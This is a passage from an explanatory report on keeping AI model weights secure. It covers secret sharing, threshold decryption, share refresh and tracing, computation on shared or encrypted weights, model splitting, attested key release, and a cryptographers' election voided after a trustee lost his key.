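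*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) removed this weakness. The dealer uses a second public number, *h*, chosen so that nobody knows which power of *g* it is, and a second random polynomial. Instead of *g*ˢ, the dealer publishes *g*ˢ × *h*ᵗ, where *t* is the constant term of the second polynomial, and disguises the other coefficients in the same way. Each custodian gets one value from each polynomial, *y* and *z*, and checks *g*ʸ × *h*ᶻ against the published numbers. For every possible secret, exactly one value of *t* would have produced the same published number, so the published numbers reveal nothing about the secret, however powerful the attacker's computer.

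Pedersen's version doubles the length of each share to 64 bytes, and a dealer who worked out how *h* relates to *g* could hand out false shares that passed the check. The dealer would have to do this before sending the last share, so a breakthrough thirty years later would not help the dealer, but it could help a dishonest custodian forge a share at recovery. Pedersen's version still seems the better choice for a key that must stay secret for decades.

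Pedersen also proved that if custodians only check what the dealer sends, no scheme can both protect the secret and prevent false shares against unlimited computing power. If even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not make a false share that passed the check, two conspirators with the same power could search for any third share that passed, and it would always give them the real secret. *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that replaces discrete logarithms with hash functions, which produce short fingerprints of data. Its shares are three times as long as Feldman's.

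### A key that nobody has seen

The custodians can do without a dealer if each acts as one. In distributed key generation, each of the five picks a random number and divides it among all five with a verifiable scheme. Each custodian then adds up the five shares received. These totals are shares of a key equal to the sum of the five random numbers, because adding polynomials adds their constant terms, and nobody has calculated the key itself. Pedersen proved that the key is completely random as long as one custodian picks at random and fewer than the threshold conspire. With Feldman's method, the custodians can also multiply their five published values of *C*₀ to get *g* to the power of the key, which serves as a public key for encryption.

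The order in which the custodians publish their numbers can matter. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira about the trustees who hold election keys, describes an attack on a scheme that needs all three of its trustees. The third trustee waits for the others to publish *K*₁ and *K*₂, picks a private key *d*, and publishes *g*ᵈ divided by *K*₁ × *K*₂. The product of all three numbers is then *g*ᵈ, and only the third trustee knows the private key. The third trustee doesn't know the secret number behind its own published number, so it cannot divide that secret honestly, but it can invent values that pass the one honest trustee's check.

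The attack works when there are fewer honest custodians than the threshold. In a 3-of-5 scheme with two dishonest custodians, the three honest ones check enough points to prevent it. The 6-of-9 scheme, which offered the best protection against loss and theft in the earlier comparison, is more exposed because five dishonest custodians leave only four honest ones. Custodians can protect themselves by committing to their numbers before anyone reveals them, or by each proving that they know the secret behind their published number. Benaloh and colleagues found that an earlier paper, which claimed security for any threshold, had overlooked the attack. The voting system Belenios relied on that paper but had added a different safeguard, which Benaloh and colleagues proved sufficient.

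In *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, Chen and Lindell proved that a version of Feldman's scheme is secure for any threshold, provided that fewer custodians than the threshold are dishonest. A dishonest custodian can make the process fail but cannot leave an honest one with a bad share. Their protocols take two rounds, so each custodian can connect twice, at convenient times. In one variant, custodians who are online can check the shares meant for those who are offline. Shoup (2025) designed a simpler way to send encrypted shares that others can check without decrypting them, and expects it to be fast enough for committees of up to about 13.

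Simplicity matters because the custodians also have to trust the software. Benaloh and colleagues describe a method for three trustees round a table. Each generates a private key and gives a copy to the person on the left, and the shared key is the sum of all three. Any two trustees then hold all three keys, but one alone has only two. An expert can read the key-generation code on the spot because it is only about a dozen lines long. Code for larger thresholds is much longer, and in practice the trustees usually all run the same program from one supplier. A dishonest supplier could make that program leak every share. Distributed key generation therefore removes the need to trust a dealer only if enough custodians can use, or at least inspect, software from elsewhere.

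### Using the key without assembling it

The earlier two-holder example of threshold decryption was a form of ElGamal, a public-key encryption method from the 1980s. The encryption here is hybrid: a fast cipher encrypts the model, and ElGamal encrypts only the data key. With Shamir's shares, any three of five custodians can decrypt the data key.

Suppose the private key is 42 and the five custodians hold the same shares as before. The public key is 16⁴² = 25 modulo 389.

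1. The laboratory encrypts a checkpoint with a new data key, which is 55 in this example.
2. Its software picks a random number, 10, and computes 16¹⁰ = 216 and a mask, 25¹⁰ = 164. It multiplies the data key by the mask to get 73, stores 216 and 73 beside the ciphertext, and erases everything else.
3. To open the checkpoint, custodians 1, 3 and 5 each raise 216 to the power of their own share. Their devices send out 335, 93 and 216.
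4. A combining machine raises these results to the powers 14, 23 and 61, the same weights that the three custodians used to recover the secret before, and multiplies them. The result is the mask, 164, because the weighted shares add up to 42 in the exponent.
5. The machine divides 73 by 164 to get 55, and decrypts the checkpoint.

Real systems use far larger numbers, and usually turn the mask into a string of random-looking bytes instead of multiplying by it. The custodians play no part in the first two steps, so a laboratory can encrypt a new checkpoint every hour without contacting them.

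The private key never appears in any of these steps. The data key appears whole on the machine that encrypts the checkpoint and again, at step 5, on the combining machine, which also holds the decrypted weights. Running the model on weights that stay split into shares would avoid this second exposure but would take much more computation. As in the two-holder version, decrypting one checkpoint leaves the others encrypted.

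Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) proved that threshold ElGamal is secure if an attacker cannot tell the mask from a random number, which is a standard assumption. Their proof does not cover attackers who get custodians to decrypt altered ciphertexts, and ElGamal is weak against these attackers. Suppose the custodians refuse to open the checkpoint stored with 216 and 73. The requester could multiply 216 by 16 and 73 by 25, and come back with 344 and 269. These numbers look unrelated to the first pair but give the same data key.

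As one defence, whoever encrypts a data key can attach a proof that they made the ciphertext themselves, and the custodians can check this proof before helping to decrypt it. Brzuska and colleagues found that a standard way of strengthening ordinary encryption like this can fail when the key is divided, and they designed two alternatives. A model's custodians could also keep their own list of the stored pairs and refuse to decrypt anything else.

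A custodian might also send a wrong result to spoil an opening. With Feldman's published numbers, each custodian can attach a proof that the result came from the right share, and the others can ignore any result without one. The quantum threat to Feldman's scheme applies to ElGamal too, because anyone who can find discrete logarithms can compute the private key from the public key. A laboratory that opens its checkpoints often may accept this risk for convenience, but dividing the data key by Shamir's method is safer for an archive that has to stay closed for fifty years.

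### New shares for old

A thief who steals one share a year from a 3-of-5 scheme has the key in the third year. To prevent this, the custodians can refresh their shares by adding a random polynomial whose constant term is zero. The secret is the height of the curve at *x* = 0, so it stays the same while every share changes. Here they add 20*x* + 5*x*²:

| Custodian | Old share | Amount added | New share |
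|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 25 | 89 |
| 2 | 3 | 60 | 63 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 61 |
| 4 | 20 | 63 | 83 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 | 32 |

Any three new shares still give 42. But a thief who stole the shares of custodians 1 and 3 before the refresh and custodian 5's afterwards would have 64, 53 and 32, which give 90 instead. If the custodians refresh every month, the thief has to steal three shares in the same month. Any public key stays valid, so the laboratory doesn't have to change its stored files.

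In Chen and Lindell's protocol, three custodians each contribute a polynomial of this kind, so no single person chooses the changes. Anyone can check that a contribution doesn't change the key, because the published number for a constant term of zero is *g*⁰, which is 1. Without this check, one custodian could change the key and make the model permanently unreadable. A custodian who misses a refresh by mistake also puts the key at risk, because the old share can't be combined with the new ones. Suppose two of the five miss it and the other three delete their old shares. If one of those three then loses the new share, only two old shares and two new ones are left, and neither pair can recover the key.

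Resharing moves the key to different custodians, and can change the threshold. Suppose custodians 1, 3 and 5 are handing over to a new 2-of-3 committee. Each of them treats their share as a secret and divides it among the new members. Custodian 1 uses the line 64 + 10*x*, custodian 3 uses 53 + 4*x*, and custodian 5 uses 1 + 2*x*. The first new member receives 74, 57 and 3, multiplies them by the weights 14, 23 and 61, and adds the results to get 8 modulo 97. The other two get 71 and 37 in the same way. These three numbers lie on a new line, 42 + 63*x*, so any two members can recover the key, 42, even though nobody calculated it during the handover.

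Wong and Wing (2001), in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution*, added Feldman's check to this process and showed that checking the new pieces against one another is not enough. Custodian 5 could divide a 2 instead of its real share, 1, and the new pieces would still agree with one another. The new members therefore also need to check the old shares against the numbers published when the key was first divided.

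Chen and Lindell use similar methods to add a custodian without changing the threshold. To remove a custodian, the others refresh their shares and leave that person out. The removed custodian's old share doesn't work with the new shares, but it still works with the other old ones. The old curve still passes through 42 at *x* = 0, so any three people who kept their old shares can recover the key.

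In a 3-of-5 scheme, a refresh protects the key only if at least three custodians, a blocking group, delete their old shares. They cannot prove to one another that they did. Staff turnover makes this harder, because after ten years several former committees may each hold enough old shares to open the model. The only complete remedy is to encrypt the model under a new data key and destroy every copy of the old ciphertext and the old weights.

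### Tracing a share that someone sold

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2021), imagined an advertisement offering $100 to any company that would sell its share of a customer's secret. Instead of handing over the share itself, the company could run a program that disguised it, and the buyer would feed the results into a "reconstruction box", a second program that recovers the secret. With Shamir's scheme, the seller has little to fear even if the customer obtains all this material, because the customer dealt the shares, knows every one of them, and so could have fabricated the evidence.

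Traceable secret sharing is meant to produce evidence that would convince a judge and to prevent a dishonest dealer from framing an honest custodian. Goyal and colleagues did this by including in each share a part that the dealer never sees. The length of their shares grows with the square of the secret's length. Baghery and colleagues report that Boneh, Partap and Rotem reduced share length in 2024 to twice the length of the secret, with a method that needs only two queries to the box.

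Shamir's formula helps explain how two queries can be enough to identify the custodians who sold their shares. Suppose custodians 1 and 3 sell a box that contains their shares and outputs the key when given a third. An investigator enters custodian 5's share, which is 1, and gets 42, then enters 2 and gets 6. Modulo 97, the output has risen by 61, which is custodian 5's weight when the other two are custodians 1 and 3. No other pair would give this result. The method isn't reliable with ordinary shares, because custodians 1 and 4 would produce the same change as custodians 2 and 3. It also doesn't prevent framing, which is why the traceable schemes need longer shares.

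A box that applies Feldman's check would reject the false share used in the second question and return no answer, so tracing conflicts with protection against a dishonest dealer. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoids this conflict by having the dealer create dummy shares at the start and publish check values for both the dummy and real shares, so that the box cannot distinguish between them. Tracing took the prototype 0.23 seconds with 32 custodians and 78 seconds with 256.

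Baghery and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that a box could erase itself after one question. Their own scheme ties each share to its holder's identity and requires proof of that link whenever someone uses the share. They argue that a buyer won't pay for a share that fails the check. This makes sense if the buyer must use the shares in a system that enforces the check. But a buyer who already has a model's ciphertext needs only the data key, and can test the key by trying to decrypt the file.

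In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) showed that it is easy to build boxes that defeat the tracing guarantees of all earlier schemes, and designed new schemes that meet a stricter definition. In *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, Farràs and Guiot (2026) achieved one form of tracing without assuming that any calculation is hard. They also proved an impossibility result for boxes that can store earlier questions, as any ordinary program can.

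Most schemes also give one investigator a secret tracing key, which could be a problem for governments that don't trust one another. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the investigator with a threshold number of custodians, and anyone can verify the result.

All of these schemes require the investigator to obtain the box. That might happen with a criminal who advertises for shares, but an intelligence service that bought two shares of a model's key would have no reason to let anyone else have its box. Tracing also works only when fewer custodians than the threshold sell their shares. In a 3-of-5 scheme, three custodians can recover the data key together and sell that instead, and the key doesn't identify them because any three custodians would recover the same 32 bytes.

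## Measured costs of running a model that stays protected

A divided key protects a model in storage, but even with threshold decryption, the whole weights end up on the machine that runs the model. Researchers have tried to reduce this exposure by having servers compute on shares of the weights, by computing on encrypted numbers, by keeping a small but vital part of the model on a safe machine, and by releasing the key only to chips that can prove what software they are running. The methods with the strongest proofs are by far the slowest. In practice, all these methods start from a model trained in the ordinary way, so the developer's machines have held the whole weights at least once.

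### Computing on shares

In secure multi-party computation, servers that each hold shares of some data calculate a result together without revealing the data to one another. In *SecureRouter*, Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026) ran language models this way on two servers that held shares of both the weights and the user's input. They used the simplest kind of share, random-looking numbers that add up to the secret.

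Two servers can add secret-shared numbers without exchanging any messages. Suppose a weight is 42, the input is 10, and all the arithmetic is modulo 97. Server A holds 80 as its share of the weight and 33 as its share of the input, and server B holds 59 and 74. Server A adds its two shares to get 16, and server B gets 36. These are shares of 52, the correct sum.

Multiplication is harder, because (80 + 59) × (33 + 74) includes 80 × 74 and 59 × 33, and neither server has both of the numbers in either product. The standard solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, is to prepare two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and their product, *c*, and to give each server a share of all three:

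| | Server A | Server B | Total (modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 | 59 | 42 |
| Input | 33 | 74 | 10 |
| *a* | 50 | 67 | 20 |
| *b* | 90 | 10 | 3 |
| *c* | 25 | 35 | 60 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of the weight, and its share of *b* from its share of the input. Server A gets 30 and 40, and server B gets 89 and 64.
2. The servers send each other these results and add them up. Both now know that the weight minus *a* is 22 and the input minus *b* is 7. This reveals nothing about the weight or the input, because *a* and *b* are random and neither server knows them.
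3. The product of the weight and the input equals *c* + 22*b* + 7*a* + 22 × 7. Each server works out the first three terms from its own shares, and server A also adds the last one. Server A gets 84 and server B gets 45. These add up to 32, which is what 42 × 10 = 420 leaves after dividing by 97.

The servers need a fresh *a*, *b* and *c* for each new pair of secrets. If they masked two weights with the same *a*, they would learn the difference between the weights, just as custodians can compare two keys when a dealer reuses its coefficients. Anyone who knew *a* and saw the 22 could work out the weight, so the servers must either get these numbers from a dealer they trust or generate them jointly, which takes more messages.

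Servers can multiply many numbers in one exchange, but the steps between a network's layers are harder. One such step, softmax, uses exponentials and division to turn a list of scores into proportions. This takes very little computation on an ordinary chip, but secure computation needs many rounds of messages to do it. Zhang and colleagues report that steps of this kind account for more than 77% of the running time.

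The tests used three versions of BERT, a family of models that classify text instead of writing it. Each server had one graphics card, and a 10-gigabit-per-second network connected the servers.

| Model | Parameters | Time per input | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 4.1 seconds | 1.9 GB |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 70 seconds | 59 GB |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 200 seconds | 156 GB |

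Without protection, BERT-base takes less than a second. Much of the delay comes from the network, since moving 156 GB over that link takes one to two minutes at full speed, depending on how evenly the traffic is split between the two directions.

*SecureRouter* saves time by sending easy inputs to smaller models, without revealing to either server which model it is using. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it sent 55% of the inputs to BERT-large and the rest to two other models. The average time fell from 200 to 134 seconds, and accuracy fell from 75.5% to 75.1%. Zhang and colleagues calculated this average time from each model's running time and the router's choices, because running every input would have taken too long. When they used models that other researchers had redesigned for secure computation, the router cut the time from 38 seconds to about 19.

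A model with a trillion parameters is about 3,000 times larger than BERT-large. In these tests, traffic grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, one pass through a trillion-parameter model would move more than 400 terabytes and take days on the same network. A chatbot makes one pass for each token it writes. The traffic could be much lower, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and better methods and faster links would also shorten the time. But two governments sharing a model would want their servers in different countries, and every exchange between continents adds about a tenth of a second.

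Both the weights and the input stay hidden as long as the two servers follow the protocol and their owners don't pool their data. Two servers under one administrator therefore offer little protection. With separate owners, the arrangement gives much tighter control than a divided key, because both servers have to take part in every answer and either owner can stop the model by switching off their server. A team that wanted to ask a small but dangerous research model a few dozen questions might well accept three minutes per question. The arrangement doesn't stop people who can ask unlimited questions from training a copy on the answers.

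### Encrypting the prompt or the weights

With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer works directly on ciphertext and produces an encrypted result without having the key. With ElGamal, the encryption method used in the earlier example of threshold decryption, anyone can multiply two ciphertexts part by part to get a ciphertext of the product of the two hidden numbers. A fully homomorphic scheme also allows addition, and with both operations a computer can run a close approximation of a neural network.

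The overhead comes largely from noise. Each ciphertext contains a little random noise, which keeps it secure but grows with every multiplication until nobody can decrypt the result. The software must either use very large ciphertexts that leave room for the noise or stop now and then to reduce it, which is slow.

Most work on language models uses homomorphic encryption to encrypt the user's prompt. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, describe the aim as letting an untrusted server run a model without learning what the user has sent. One such system, running on eight graphics cards, takes 15 seconds to produce the first token of its answer to a prompt with 128 encrypted tokens, and about one second for each token after that. That is about 45 words a minute, which is slow for a chatbot.

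Encrypting only the prompts protects the user but not the model's owner. The server multiplies the encrypted prompts by unencrypted weights, so anyone who breaks into it can copy the model as easily as before. The speed of a model that works on encrypted prompts therefore doesn't indicate the overhead of hiding weights.

Users can also run a model while its weights stay encrypted. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PrivDNN*, measured this on LeNet-5, a 1990s network that reads handwritten digits and has only tens of thousands of weights. With every weight encrypted, a batch of 5,000 images took 5,647 seconds, or just over an hour and a half. The encrypted weights of a single layer took up 151 GB.

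Encrypting all the weights would suit custodians very well if the computation were practical. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that several parties could divide the key to an encrypted model and so keep control over how others use it. Anyone could hold a copy and run it, but its answers would be encrypted, and a quorum of custodians would have to decrypt each one. The custodians could also make every copy unusable at once by destroying enough of their shares.

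However, a quorum that decrypted answers for strangers would need to know what it was decrypting. Ren and colleagues describe a user who sends the key-holder encrypted weights instead of encrypted results. The two look alike, so the key-holder decrypts the weights and gives the model away. Their defence is to have the key-holder pass the decrypted numbers through an extra layer with secret weights before returning them. This lowered accuracy by no more than 0.1%. A quorum would face the same trick, and would need either a defence like this or proof of where each ciphertext came from.

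### Keeping back part of the model

Cutting the weights into plain pieces and giving each party one has much less overhead, but it is not secret sharing. Someone who knows the first two digits of a four-digit PIN has only 100 possibilities left, whereas someone with one secret share of the PIN still has all 10,000. Models are even less suited to being cut up than PINs, because a thief doesn't need the exact missing weights and can train replacements that do the same job.

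Martic and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, measured how much training it takes to replace a missing part of a split network. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the others, so both must take part whenever the network runs. Bob then turns dishonest and tries to replace Alice's layer. The researchers assumed that he has all the original training data, and they divided the amount of retraining he needs by the amount of original training. A result of 1 would mean that having his own layers saved Bob no training.

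To test how much training a thief would need to make up for missing weights, researchers trained several networks, reset one part of each to random values and trained it again. The image-recognition networks AlexNet and ResNet50 needed about 40% of their original training to recover fully. A thief willing to accept slightly worse performance could often manage with much less training. If the same proportion applied to GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, a thief with most of the weights would have to spend about $31 million for a full recovery.

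Martic and colleagues made AlexNet's layers 50% larger and 50% smaller, which changed the number of parameters about tenfold, and found that the size of the missing piece made no significant difference to how hard the network was to repair. The kind of network mattered more. Networks that play video games were harder to repair because a damaged network no longer plays well enough to produce useful training data. Repair became much easier when the attacker also had recordings of the undamaged network playing, so an owner who splits such a model has to guard those recordings too.

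These results are an upper limit on how hard the task is, since an attacker may know better methods. The researchers tried four methods and thought it likely that much faster ones exist. They also expected that repair would be easy if a few weights were taken from every layer instead of one whole layer. None of the networks was a language model.

Microsoft researchers took up the idea for language models six years later. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, wanted to run most of a model on a cheap, untrusted machine, such as a customer's laptop, and keep the most valuable part on a trusted server. To find that part, they used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a layer's table of weights, *W*, as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength:

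*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *u* and *v* is a list of numbers, and each *σ* measures the strength of its pattern. The trusted server keeps the first few patterns, and the laptop gets the sum of the rest. In tests on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, removing fewer than ten patterns from certain layers in one part of the model ruined it. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from around 10 to the thousands.

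The laptop's owner might still work out the missing patterns by watching the numbers that go in and out of a layer and solving equations. SLIP prevents this by masking the numbers. Suppose, again modulo 97, that the laptop has a weight of 5 and the server wants it multiplied by 10. The server adds a random mask, 60, to the 10 and sends 70, so the laptop's owner sees only a random number. The laptop returns 5 × 70, which is 59. The server has already worked out that 5 × 60 is 9, so it subtracts 9 from 59 to get 50.

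Each mask can be used only once, and to prepare it the server must do the same multiplication that it offloads to the laptop. SLIP therefore only lets the server do some of the work when it is less busy, and Refael and colleagues acknowledge that this preparation takes a lot of computation. They did not time a real deployment, but in their simulation of a simplified Llama 2 model, the laptop took 150 milliseconds, the network 71 and the server less than one. SLIP also gives the prompt to both machines, so it hides some of the weights but not the user's input.

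Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) proved in *SLIP-SEC* that the masked messages reveal nothing about the server's part, however powerful the attacker's computer. They also added a check on the laptop's arithmetic, in which the server combines the returned numbers using secret random multipliers and compares the result with one it can calculate for itself. With arithmetic modulo 97, a false answer would have a 1 in 97 chance of passing one check and about a 1 in 900,000 chance of passing three. Real systems use a far larger prime, which makes a false answer even less likely to pass.

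Their proof assumes that the laptop's part of the model is safe to reveal, meaning that it helps a thief no more than asking the complete model questions would. Nobody has proved this for any language model. The evidence is an experiment in which Refael and colleagues tried to repair Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by training its exposed part on a public set of instructions. The model did not recover when the laptop had 92% to 97.5% of it, though recovery became easier as the exposed part grew. Their attack was much weaker than the one in the DeepMind study, where Bob had all the training data. A state that had stolen 95% of a valuable model could use far more text and computing power than this test did.

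Obfuscation would hide the weights inside the software itself, so that anyone could run the model but nobody could read the weights. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate of the time and storage obfuscation needs even for a trivial task, checking whether 32 bits are all 1. Preparing the program takes 23.5 minutes, storing it takes 11.6 GB, and running it once takes 77 seconds.

*PrivDNN* combines splitting with homomorphic encryption. The owner encrypts only the most important parts of an image classifier and gives the user the rest unencrypted. The software tests the classifier's filters (small pattern detectors) one at a time and encrypts those whose loss would most reduce an unauthorised user's accuracy. Encrypting five of LeNet-5's 22 filters reduced the time for 5,000 images from 5,647 to 190 seconds. But someone who ignored the five encrypted filters could still read about 81% of the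 digits, compared with 99% for an authorised user.

Ren and colleagues then attacked their own system. They reset the encrypted filters to random values and retrained the network on up to 1,000 labelled pictures, assuming that the thief lacked the owner's training data. The table shows the results for traffic signs and for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its first column gives the percentage of filters encrypted in the first two layers.

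| Pictures and filters encrypted | Authorised user | Thief, no retraining | Thief, 100 pictures | Thief, 1,000 pictures | New network, 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 50% | 94.3% | 69.0% | 86.1% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Traffic signs, 75% | 94.3% | 38.0% | 68.7% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 90.8% | 55.9% | 73.4% | 83.6% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 75% | 90.5% | 24.9% | 21.8% | 58.2% | 49.9% |

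Ren and colleagues call the protected networks relatively resilient, and argue that the last few points of accuracy are the hardest to regain. That seems fair for the bottom row, where the thief did only slightly better than someone starting from nothing, even though 98% of the network's filters were visible. But in the row above, the stolen pieces raised accuracy from 49.9% to 83.6% with the same 1,000 pictures. An owner can't tell in advance which of these outcomes a new model will resemble, and can test only known attacks. With a 3-of-5 secret-shared key, by contrast, two custodians who combine their shares can't recover any part of the model to retrain.

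### Releasing the key to an approved chip

Some recent processors can run software in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. They can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the hardware and software in use. An owner can encrypt a model, send it to a customer's data centre and release the key only to a machine with the right attestation. The chip computes on decrypted weights, which avoids the extra arithmetic and traffic of the encrypted methods.

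In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard for doing this, the Weight Custody Manifest. Companies already use sealed processors to keep customers' data from whoever runs the model. OPAQUE's standard is meant to keep the model from the customer. The model's owner signs a list of conditions, and a service called a key broker enforces them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange:

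1. The software that will run the model asks the broker for a challenge, which is valid only once. This prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation.
2. The processor, and the graphics chip if the owner requires it, signs a statement containing the challenge, a fingerprint of the running software and a transport key, which the broker can use to encrypt a reply.
3. The broker checks the signatures, traces the certificates back to the manufacturer, and makes sure that the statement is fresh and that nobody has revoked the certificates.
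4. If everything matches the owner's conditions, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only that software can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The owner can withdraw access if conditions change. The broker can then refuse the next request, but it can't take back a key it has already sent, so withdrawal also depends on the approved software erasing its copy.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The much simpler public demonstration runs the broker and the model's software as one ordinary program, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 tests all pass, but they also use made-up certificates and skip the graphics chip's signatures. They are evidence that the code follows its own rules, but an owner would still have to test the actual machines, as Help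 Net Security points out.

The most serious weakness is the chip. Each one contains a secret signing key, and researchers have shown that physical attacks on such chips are possible. A thief who extracted this key could sign a false statement that an approved chip was running approved software. The signature would be valid, so the broker would send the model's key to the thief. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and cites research on physical attacks. An owner could reduce the risk by accepting only particular chips in a guarded building, so that a key extracted from a chip bought elsewhere would be useless.

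Custodians could govern the broker in two ways. The simpler is to require three of five officers to sign the list of conditions before the broker acts on it. This is multi-party approval, so the whole key still exists inside the broker.

The five custodians could instead each have their own broker. Before running the model, a machine would send its attestation to all five brokers. Each custodian would check it independently and, if satisfied, encrypt one share of the data key to the machine's transport key. With three shares, the approved software could rebuild the data key inside the sealed memory.

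This arrangement removes the need to trust any single broker, but the custodians must still trust the chip. All five would rely on the same manufacturer's signature, so anyone who extracted one signing key could deceive them all. They could guard against this with a check that doesn't depend on the signature, such as telephoning the data centre or sending an inspector. That is practical for a research model that someone opens twice a year. A commercial model runs on many machines that restart at all hours, so the custodians would have to automate their approval, leaving five programs that apply the same rule to the same evidence.

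The table below leaves out the developer, who had the whole model after training it.

| Method | Who could see the whole weights | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Divided key, ordinary machine | Anyone who controls the machine while the model runs | Normal speed after decryption |
| Two servers computing on shares | The servers' owners acting together, or someone who breaks into both | 200 seconds and 156 GB per input, for 340 million parameters |
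| Homomorphic encryption of prompts | Anyone who controls the server | About one second per token on eight graphics cards, after 15 seconds for the first |
| Homomorphic encryption of all weights | Whoever holds the decryption key, or a quorum if it is divided | 5,647 seconds for 5,000 images of digits |
| SLIP | Anyone who controls the trusted server; the other machine's owner has most of the weights and might retrain the rest | About 72 milliseconds added, in a simulation |
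| PrivDNN | The model's owner; the user has most of the weights and might retrain the rest | 190 seconds for 5,000 images of digits |
| Approved chip, one key broker | Anyone who has the ciphertext and either controls the broker or has extracted an accepted chip's signing key | The public tests check logic, not speed |
| Approved chip, key divided among five brokers | Anyone who has the ciphertext and either controls three brokers or has extracted an accepted chip's signing key | Untested |

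## What happened when institutions shared keys

The earlier comparison of schemes used a 10% risk per share and assumed that what happens to one share doesn't affect the others. Take a 5% risk of loss instead, on the same assumption. The chance that at least *k* of the *n* shares go missing is then

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* shares out of *n*. For loss, *k* is the size of a blocking group, *n* − *t* + 1. In a 2-of-3 scheme, two missing shares are enough. The chance that exactly two go missing is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, and the chance that all three do is 0.0125%, which makes 0.725% altogether. The same formula gives the risk of theft, with *k* = *t* and a 5% chance that a thief gets any particular share.

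These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose each share still has a 5% chance of going missing, but one percentage point of that comes from a single event that hits every share at once, such as a fault in software that all the custodians use. The table compares this case with full independence, and treats theft the same way.

| Scheme | Key lost, independent | Key lost, with a shared event | Key stolen, independent | Key stolen, with a shared event |
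|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 12.5% | 0.0125% | 1.0% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 1.5% | 0.73% | 1.5% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.12% | 1.1% |

The shared event makes both risks about nine times higher for the 3-of-5 scheme, and adding custodians would not bring them below 1%. With the 3-of-3 scheme, losing the key becomes slightly less likely because losses now tend to happen together, but theft becomes eighty times more likely. The choice of threshold makes little difference to the risk of theft once a shared event is the main danger.

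Four well-documented cases show how far real custodians have met the assumption. One involved a decryption key, like the key to an encrypted model. The other three involved signing keys, which fail in somewhat different ways.

### A lost key in a cryptographers' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research runs the main conferences in its field and elects its board online. In 2025 it was filling seven posts using Helios, a web-based system that encrypts votes and adds them up without decrypting them individually. Three trustees had each generated a private key, and all three keys were needed to decrypt the total. The association chose this 3-of-3 arrangement so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or see the result early.

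Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025). Two trustees then uploaded their parts of the decryption. The third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key, in what the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The association voided the election and reran it from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and voter list. Yung resigned as a trustee.

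For the rerun, the association moved to a 2-of-3 threshold and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Readers who commented on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, pointed out that any two trustees could now collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. One of them proposed a 3-of-5 threshold, which works even if two keys are lost and still takes three people to abuse.

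The association's choice of 2-of-3 is defensible because it had just seen a key disappear, it knew of no case of collusion, and two dishonest trustees could learn only how colleagues had voted for a board. The objection is stronger for a dangerous model. The 3-of-5 proposal answers it but requires finding two more people whom everyone trusts.

A simpler remedy would have been for each of the three trustees to keep a second copy of their key in a different place. If each copy has a 5% chance of going missing, a trustee loses both with probability 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of the three does is 0.75%, almost the same as with 2-of-3. A thief has two places to look for each key but still needs all three keys, so the risk of theft is 0.09%, about an eighth of the 2-of-3 figure. Two colluding trustees would not have enough keys. The calculation fails if a trustee keeps both copies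 in the same bag, and second copies don't help if a trustee refuses to take part or dies without telling anyone where the copies are.

Benaloh and colleagues describe an election at the Belgian university UCLouvain that worked this way. The trustees met in person and generated their keys on laptops without hard disks or network connections. Each trustee saved their key on several USB sticks, and the trustees then destroyed the CDs they had used to start the laptops.

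A lower threshold also brings problems. The podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025) pointed out that creating the shares and getting them safely to their holders takes work. The speakers said, "No one has ever made anything easier by introducing threshold cryptography," but still thought it worth having because the secret can be recovered even if one share is lost.

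Nobody discovered the loss until the trustees needed the key. If Yung had lost it before voting opened, a simple test on the opening day would have saved a month of voting. The association's failure did unusually little harm, since the voters could vote again. If the key to an encrypted model were lost, its owner would have to train the model again, and old research records lost the same way could not be recreated.

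### Ceremonies for the internet's root key

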